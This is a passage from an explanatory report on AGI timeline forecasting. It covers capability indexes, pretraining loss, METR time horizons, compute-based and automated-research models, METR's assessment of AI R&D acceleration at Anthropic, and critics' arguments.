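where the logistic function turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models can then have comparable ratings even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests together. When models master an old benchmark, harder ones continue the scale.

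Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra, which had come out about two months earlier. At the estimated rate, the best score would have risen by two or three points in that time. One model is too little evidence for a new trend, but this result shows no sign of a slowdown.

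Extending this line gives a date that is hard to interpret. If general AI needed a score of 200, to pick a number for illustration, the remaining 26 points would take a little under two years at 14 points a year. But the index has no natural unit, so a rise from 160 to 174 may not be the same amount of progress as a rise from 146 to 160. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models some of Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on the index.

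The rate of improvement has also changed before, roughly doubling in 2024, when companies began to make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no such acceleration in an index based on WeirdML, a test that allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because the new training did not focus on working under such tight limits.

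In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's rate of progress rose by a similar factor in late 2025, and its models then took the lead. The best scores at each date could therefore suggest that AI progress keeps accelerating, even though each company may have sped up only once, after adopting the same method. If so, forecasters should extend the current rate but not assume that it will double again.

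### The faster fall in pretraining loss

Both of these trends measure finished models. Pretraining loss measures the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. It is the average of

−log(probability the model gave to the correct next piece of text)

over text that the model has not seen, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gives the correct next piece a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

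In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that tracking this kind of prediction is key to understanding AI progress. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of the values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

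Two days later, METR published an analysis of the 13 OpenAI models in the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 takes between five and six months at the new rate, compared with more than three years at the old one.

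The new rate is based on less than a year of data from one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord worries the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and that a change in how models split text into pieces might affect the comparison.

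Even if the fall is real, OpenAI may only have been catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that the company had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It could then have applied two years of accumulated research and computing power within a few months. If so, the steep fall would end once OpenAI had used up the backlog. gw presents this as a possibility that any other explanation has to improve on, which seems fair.

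Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The loss of OpenAI's models also hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while its products improved greatly, so a forecaster relying on loss alone would have missed nearly all of that progress.

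The reverse happened in 2026, when loss fell much faster but capability indexes stayed on trend. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested in a note that models may differ in how well they use longer output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This is a hypothesis, and METR says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research.

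### Tasks with checkable answers and ordinary work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs because they come with clear instructions, need no knowledge of a particular company, and can be scored by a program. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who take longer than someone who already knows the project. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program runs a check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people nevertheless share METR's chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large fraction of knowledge workers.

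The November update included tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Research depends heavily on such judgment, so a work-week horizon on software tasks doesn't mean AI can do a week of a researcher's job.

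Data from inside AI companies point the same way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares models' 80% horizons on real research tasks at OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the same models' scores on the Epoch index. The estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. For the best models of early September, Naam cites an estimate of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

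The estimate of 26.7 hours may be too high. METR measured 3.1 hours in May, so the horizon would have had to double about every five weeks over the summer. Real assignments can also be impossible or badly described, an objection that Naam discusses. If a tenth of them are impossible, an agent needs to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Still, METR's 3.1 hours is about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, and these objections probably don't explain all of that gap.

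The effect on a forecast depends on whether the two horizons grow at the same rate. If they do, a 15-fold gap is only about four doublings, so real work lags behind the benchmark by about 16 months if horizons double every four months. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, though from different starting levels. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October, which would mean the lag is growing. A few months of data from one company can't establish whether the rates differ, but more reports of this kind could.

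### Whether the doubling time will stay the same

Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. The doubling time has since shortened, which has revived the case for faster-than-exponential growth. One argument, made in the LessWrong discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, is that AI's success rate now falls less steeply with task length than it used to. If it stopped falling with task length altogether, the horizon would be infinite.

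An infinite horizon sounds absurd, but it would mean only that length no longer makes a task harder for the AI. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon then goes from 3.1 hours to a work-year in 25 months instead of 37. After 40 months it is infinite, because

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40

Growth could also slow. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the recent acceleration came from companies scaling up reinforcement learning until it used about as much computing power as pretraining. They can do this only once, and it might bring the older trend forward by less than a year in total. *METR time horizons now 10x year* also expected a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months suggests that this had not happened by November 2026.

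Short-term forecasts of the horizon have been wrong in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen fairly good arguments that the 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours on the tasks METR was using then. In early 2026, a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, which is less than half the reported work week.

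### No known value for general AI

Even a perfect forecast of the horizon would not determine when general AI arrives, because how long a horizon it would require is also uncertain. If a forecaster thinks the required horizon could be anywhere from one month of work to ten years, that is a 120-fold range, or nearly seven doublings. This adds about 28 months of uncertainty to the arrival date if the horizon doubles every four months, and about four years if it doubles every seven months.

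How useful software horizons are for forecasting AGI depends on the definition. They are most useful for forecasting an Automated Coder, which has to do the kind of work that METR tests. They are less useful for the expert panel's AGI, which has to do 90% of the tasks in every office job, because its arrival date depends on whichever occupation is hardest to automate. They are almost no use for forecasting the physical half of HLMI, because progress on a coding benchmark doesn't show when machines will be able to do physical work such as repairing a roof.

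## Forecasting with models of computing power and automated research

A trend line is reliable only while the causes of the trend stay much the same, so some forecasters model the causes of AI progress directly. Early models dealt mostly with computing power, while newer ones also include AI's effect on AI research.

### Biological anchors

The oldest models compare computers with brains. The roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) turned the comparison into a full probability forecast. "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as big as that of the Industrial Revolution.

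As Epoch AI explains in a summary, Cotra treated computing power as the main bottleneck. The forecast then depends on when somebody will be able to afford enough of it. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how many calculations the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. A brain that performs 10^15 calculations a second performs about 10^24 in its first 30 years. All the nervous systems in the history of evolution performed perhaps 10^41. Cotra used these figures and several in between as "anchors".
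2. Give each anchor a weight. Cotra gave them 90% in total and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low.
3. Project how much computing power the largest training run could use each year, allowing for cheaper chips, higher spending and better algorithms.
4. For each year, add up the probability of all the requirements that the supply could meet.

The median came out at about 2050, and in 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040.

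The anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, so the forecast depends heavily on their weights. But Cotra's worst error was expecting algorithms to improve by 30% a year, when they improved by roughly 200%. Her projections of spending and chip prices held up fairly well.

Suppose a company needs a million times its present effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), and its physical computing power triples every year. If algorithms improve by 30% a year, effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the company gets there in about ten years. If they improve by 200% a year, effective compute grows ninefold a year and the company gets there in a little over six.

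Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years had come from progress in algorithms. A forecast based only on the size of training runs would therefore have missed most of that growth. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training, and public estimates of that number had typically been too high.

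### Davidson's feedback loop

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, from 2023, also estimated the computing power that general AI would need, but it accounted for AI speeding up its own development. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson divided research on software and chips into many tasks and estimated the gap in effective compute between AI that could do 20% of them and AI that could do them all.

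Automating part of research can greatly increase its output. If a research project consists of 100 equally long tasks and AI does 80 of them at almost no cost, people can concentrate on the other 20 and finish up to five times as many projects. The gain is smaller if the projects also need scarce computing power for experiments.

A simplified version of the feedback is

growth rate of S = k × R^λ / S^β

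where S is how efficiently software uses computing power, R is the amount of research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Once AI does all the research, doubling S lets the same chips do twice as much research, so R doubles. Each doubling of S then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β by 0.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. If λ is smaller by 0.2, each doubling takes about 15% longer, and progress slows unless the supply of chips grows.

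With Davidson's settings, the model originally forecast AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than the model assumed, and with newer data its median forecasts fall in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its own model in December 2025. It replaces the comparison with brains with measured trends in AI's abilities, and it treats coding and research judgment separately. The full model has many more parts, but three equations show how the main ones fit together:

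```
experiments     = (coding labor)^a × (computing power for experiments)^(1 − a)
research effort = experiments × research taste
software growth = research effort / difficulty of finding new ideas
```

Research taste is skill at choosing what to investigate, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

Stage 1, automating coding, ends with an Automated Coder (AC). The December version extended the trend in METR's time horizons, then adjusted it for slower growth in chips and investment, help from AI, and the possibility that horizons grow faster than exponentially. Automated coding has a limited effect by itself. When *a* is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in coding labor produces only ten times as many experiments.

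**Stage 2, automating research taste,** ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Its length depends on how good AI's judgment is when the AC arrives and how fast that judgment improves. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, estimated in August 2026 that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as a typical one.

**Stage 3** is the feedback loop that follows, in which AI researchers build better AI researchers. The process is explosive if better research taste makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The AI Futures Project summarizes this with *b*, the time each doubling of research speed takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

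| Value of *b* | Where it comes from | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | The team's earlier model, for AI 2027 | 17 months |
| 1 | Steady doubling | 30 months |
| 1.2 | Median case in December 2025 | 45 months |

In December, *b* was below 1 in 38% of the simulations. These figures exclude growth in computing power, which the full model includes and which speeds up the last stage.

Some of the model's numbers come from data, but the AI Futures Project describes the rest as intuitive guesses. The project's forecasters also adjust the model's output by hand. In December, Lifland moved the model's date later to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data.

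### Forecasts from December 2025 to August 2026

The medians for an AC moved earlier in each update:

| Update | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came mainly from faster growth in time horizons and Kokotajlo's lower target for them. The AI Futures Project also noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

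Of the methods that the team added in August, it prefers the one that extends coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an AC. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and so a date of May 2028. His median was earlier because, in the full model, AI's help speeds up the trend.

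The main difficulty is measuring today's uplift. The table keeps Kokotajlo's other two numbers and changes only that one.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Source of the estimate | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |

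METR thought its study's figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees probably gave figures that were too high. The true figure is probably between these estimates, but this one input still leaves more than two years of uncertainty.

The forecasters also differed greatly on how late an AC might arrive. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after April 2030, while Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, had a median of January 2029.

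### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The biggest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for the study. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they did not try the unreleased models themselves.

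The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

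Unreleased models affect this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos was released and an otherwise unchanged rate. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The 1.4 estimate deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a forecast for AI as a whole should not depend on one company's version of an index.

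METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. But it reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, and that researchers had seen only "signs of life".

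Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

Both organizations' incentives matter. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it might have benefited from appearing to make rapid progress. But its public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. Brinsa reports that in August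 Anthropic publicly said the acceleration was below a factor of 2. The private version of the same document had a central estimate just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How a factor of 1.7 follows

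The AI Futures Project needed the part of the acceleration that came from AI, and estimated it at 1.7. There are two simple ways to get a number close to this from METR's figures. The first takes 80% of the increase above the old rate:

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

The second assumes that AI and other causes multiply each other's effects, and gives AI 80% of the total on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

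The table applies both of these to the other estimates of the overall pace. It uses the 80% share in every row, although METR made that guess only about Anthropic's current acceleration.

| Overall pace compared with before | AI's part, by addition | AI's part, by multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| 1.9 (Anthropic's index) | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| 2 (METR's conclusion) | 1.80 | 1.74 |
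| 3 | 2.60 | 2.41 |

The result depends much more on the choice of overall pace than on the choice of formula. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. A factor of 1.7 is far above that range, while the figure for all developers is close to its upper end.

### Why researchers would have to be much faster

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a factor of 1.7 or 2 at a company whose researchers have AI helping them all day implies a much larger speedup in the researchers' own work, because that work is only one of the things that improve AI.

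The first step is to account for training compute, which kept growing at about its old rate. Suppose compute normally accounts for a third of progress and better software for two thirds. To double total progress, software then has to contribute five thirds, or 2.5 times its normal amount. If each normally accounts for half, software progress has to triple. Cotra also estimates 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's role.

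The second step concerns experiments. In a simple model where labor and computing power for experiments matter equally,

software progress = √(labor × computing power for experiments)

so with the same computing power, progress that is two to three times as fast needs four to nine times as much labor. It also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further. Cotra's rough answer is that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, as if each of them lived through ten days for every day that passes outside.

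Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12, which fits surprisingly well and gives the argument some support, though people are poor judges of their own productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, made a more cautious estimate based on Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

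### The revision of 10 November

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts. All of them now expected a SAR to arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, AI that would be better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks, would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest, had given a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

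Slowing down is a real possibility. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to improve its models less quickly.

Lifland and colleagues tried several methods:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
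| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, assuming that software alone can sustain the feedback | Sometime in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the simulations with a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method runs the model many times with different assumptions, discards the runs that don't match what METR found, and uses the rest to estimate when a SAR arrives. The result is early because AI in the remaining runs already has good research taste, typically equal to that of a median researcher in September 2026. If the runs must also show a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates become later, because many of the earliest runs had been growing too fast.

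Most of the methods agree on 2027, but this is weaker evidence than six independent estimates would be, because several of them rely on Anthropic's recent progress or its employees' reports. If Anthropic had an unusually good year for reasons that won't last, most of these dates would be too early.

### What OpenAI's agents completed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

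Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Even when the average success rate is high, some types of work may still need people, and that work becomes the bottleneck as AI takes over the rest.

The improvement was still quick. The odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, rose from 0.30 to 0.85 in seven months. If they kept growing at that rate, the success rate would be about 71% in May 2027 and 87% in December 2027. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and researchers may give agents harder tasks as they improve, which would hide some of the progress. But a company whose agents fail an eighth of its short tasks would probably not rely only on AI researchers. Taken alone, these figures suggest that a SAR in 2027 would require either a further acceleration or much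 better results on longer tasks.

Research as a whole could be speeding up despite the gap that Naam found between benchmarks and such internal data. An agent that often fails can still help people a lot if they can quickly tell when it has failed.

### How much the assumptions matter

The December model's dates depend heavily on the shape of one curve, the growth of time horizons. With Kokotajlo's settings, changing that growth from faster than exponential to exponential delayed the predicted arrival of an AC by five years, to 2034. Using the recent doubling time of about four months brought the exponential version's date forward to 2030. Both versions are consistent with rapid AI progress, and data from before the predicted date may not be enough to tell them apart.

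The model also failed its first big test, if METR's estimates are right. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November.

An earlier correction partly caused the failure. With Lifland's median settings, the December 2025 model put full automation of coding about five years later than the AI 2027 model had. Around two of those years came from assuming that AI would help researchers less before it could do all the coding. Part of that change fixed a bug, and part allowed for ideas becoming harder to find. These corrections were reasonable, but they moved the forecast away from what METR later reported.

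The surprise also affects how much to trust the filtered model. Keeping the few runs that match the new evidence makes sense if the model's structure is right and only its settings were wrong. If the structure is wrong, those runs may match by accident, and their later course may be of little use for forecasting. Lifland and colleagues explored possible explanations for the error but could not reach strong conclusions.

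Mowshowitz was less surprised than METR's own staff or the AI Futures Project. He notes that Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5. In his view, forecasters had given too little weight to what people inside the companies were telling them. The criticism is fair, although those people also have reasons to exaggerate.

### Other causes of the acceleration

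A new way of training can speed up AI progress for a while even if people do all the research. Epoch AI found, for example, that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived.

Another possible cause is more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that it probably drove some of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because a company can run many more small experiments without making its main training runs grow faster. In the square-root model above, quadrupling the computing power for experiments doubles software progress without any extra labor. Kaplan's December statement also fits this explanation. He credits algorithms with most of the recent progress but calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

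The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If AI's own work caused the acceleration, better AI should cause more of it, but if a burst of new chips did, the acceleration will last only while companies can keep adding chips at that pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details that would let outsiders judge this.

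Forecasters can allow for the redactions by giving separate probabilities for METR being right and wrong. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that METR's account of AI's role is about right. They give a SAR a 65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if it is, and 15% if it isn't. Their overall forecast is

0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.50

Someone who trusts METR's account half as much, at 35%, gets about 33%. The redacted evidence therefore makes a difference of many percentage points to how confident a reader can be in the conclusion.

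### From automated research to general AI

Even perfect evidence about AI research would leave the date of TED-AI uncertain. The AI Futures Project calls its model's step from research ability to general ability very rough. Tadepalli argues that people who expect general AI to take a long time mostly dispute this step. They think progress in other fields depends on things AI researchers can't produce on their own computers, such as data. METR's assessment contains no evidence about that.

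A forecast of TED-AI before 2028 can be split accordingly:

P(TED-AI before 2028) = P(SAR before 2028) × P(TED-AI before 2028, given SAR before 2028)

This assumes that a SAR comes first, as it does in the model's three stages. Two people who agree about everything METR measured might both give a SAR an 80% chance of arriving before 2028. If one thinks TED-AI has a 60% chance of following in time and the other thinks 10%, their forecasts for TED-AI are 48% and 8%.

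## Arguments that general AI is distant, or that its date matters little

Forecasts that put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are usually part of a broader prediction, which Williams (2026) splits into three claims in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. The first is that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, a feedback loop known as recursive self-improvement. The second is that this loop will quickly produce systems far better than any person at virtually every mental task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive.

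Critics object to different parts of this story. Some think current methods lack an ability that general AI needs, and others think automated research will run into bottlenecks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mainly dispute the claim of a rapid transformation. A group of cognitive scientists claims to have proved that learning from data cannot produce human-like thought in any practical amount of time.

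### Abilities that current methods may lack

Yann LeCun thinks language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor. After 12 years at Meta, he founded AMI, which builds "world models", systems meant to predict what will happen in the physical world. AMI reportedly raised $1 billion for this work, so LeCun has a financial stake in being right.

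LeCun often supports this view with a calculation, which 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, sets out. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion pieces of text, nearly all the text that is publicly available. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second:

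16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

The child has therefore taken in about as much data through sight alone as the model has from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone can never produce human-level AI.

One second of sight is usually almost identical to the next, so the child's 115 terabytes contain much less than 115 terabytes of new information. Children born blind receive no visual data and still become generally intelligent. The calculation's conclusion also applies only to text, and the leading models can now process images and sound.

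LeCun made a better argument in Seoul in October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). A teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere or a robot that can do a new task without training. This gap matters a great deal for HLMI and for definitions based on efficient learning, but less for the LEAP panel's definition of AGI, which excludes physical work.

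Other critics emphasize learning on the job. In late 2025, AI companies were paying for simulated workplaces where models practiced using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) was confused by people who were excited about this training yet expected general AI soon. He argued that if AI were close to learning as people do, it could pick up such skills at work, and the companies would be wasting their money on the simulations.

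Gary Marcus's main concern is reliability when nobody can check the answers. A model that solves a certain kind of problem half the time has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If a computer can recognize a correct answer, it can pick one out from those attempts. Without such a checker, the model's answer is still wrong half the time. A checker also helps in training, because it shows which attempts to reward.

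OpenAI published a large batch of new mathematical results in October 2026. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system behind them could be a real step toward AGI, or just a clever use of artificial training data and Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. He couldn't tell which, because OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure or how often the system failed.

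The evidence from tasks without checkable answers mostly supports the critics. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a test in which leading AI agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it. Expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on such work and its performance on tasks with checkable answers.

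### Limits that AI has already passed

Language models have already passed some of the limits predicted for them. In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained on text, even "GPT-5000," would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. Chatbots have been able to say what happens to the object since at least GPT-4, released in 2023.

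Mathematics has changed the most. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve a high-school competition problem in 2024. They reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2024, Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive why models that knew so much could not connect ideas from different fields and make discoveries. Two years later, an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours.

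In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and a 16-year-old student solved combinatorial conjectures with an AI pipeline run from her laptop. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) points out that people still set the agenda, suggest initial strategies and must interpret the results. Toby Ord likewise sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics without that ability.

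LeCun now makes exceptions for the areas where AI has advanced most. He said in Seoul that outside mathematics and software development, AI only reproduces knowledge that people have accumulated (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Exceptions like these weaken a general claim about language models. But AI still can't drive everywhere, learn a job over several months, or do good research that a computer can't check.

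The best reply to the critics is that AI may do the research needed to gain the abilities it lacks. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agrees that today's AI is worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a famous mathematical problem but cannot do his video editor's job. Yet GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, and Patel expects automated AI research to make that much progress in a single year. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks AI's need for huge amounts of data will disappear fairly quickly once AI does the research.

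If they are right, an ability AI lacks today could arrive soon after AI research is automated. A missing ability therefore implies that general AI is distant only if AI can't do AI research without it, or if that research turns out to be slow.

Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü* reports that Marcus told a conference in Dubai in December 2026 that AGI would not arrive in 2027. People can check this prediction fairly soon, but if he is right, it will only weakly support his view of language models, because many people who think current methods will succeed also do not expect AGI until after 2027.

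Other results would be more informative. The missing-ability argument would be much weaker if a system based on a language model learned an unfamiliar office job over six months as well as a new employee does, or if reviewers regularly accepted open-ended research by AI agents. LeCun's version is harder to refute, because GPT-6 Astra already builds explicit models of the games it plays. If a later version reached human level, LeCun could say it had done so by becoming a world model.

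### Bottlenecks in automated research

Speeding up most of a job shortens the whole job less than people might expect. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast. That part now takes 9 days instead of 90, but the rest still takes 10, so the whole project takes 19 days, which is only about 5.3 times as fast.

In general, if AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor of *s*,

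overall speedup = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It assumes that the parts of the job happen one after another.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That part is 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The last column shows the limit set by the work that AI doesn't speed up. When AI handles 90% of the work, raising the speedup on that share from 10-fold to 100-fold less than doubles the overall pace.

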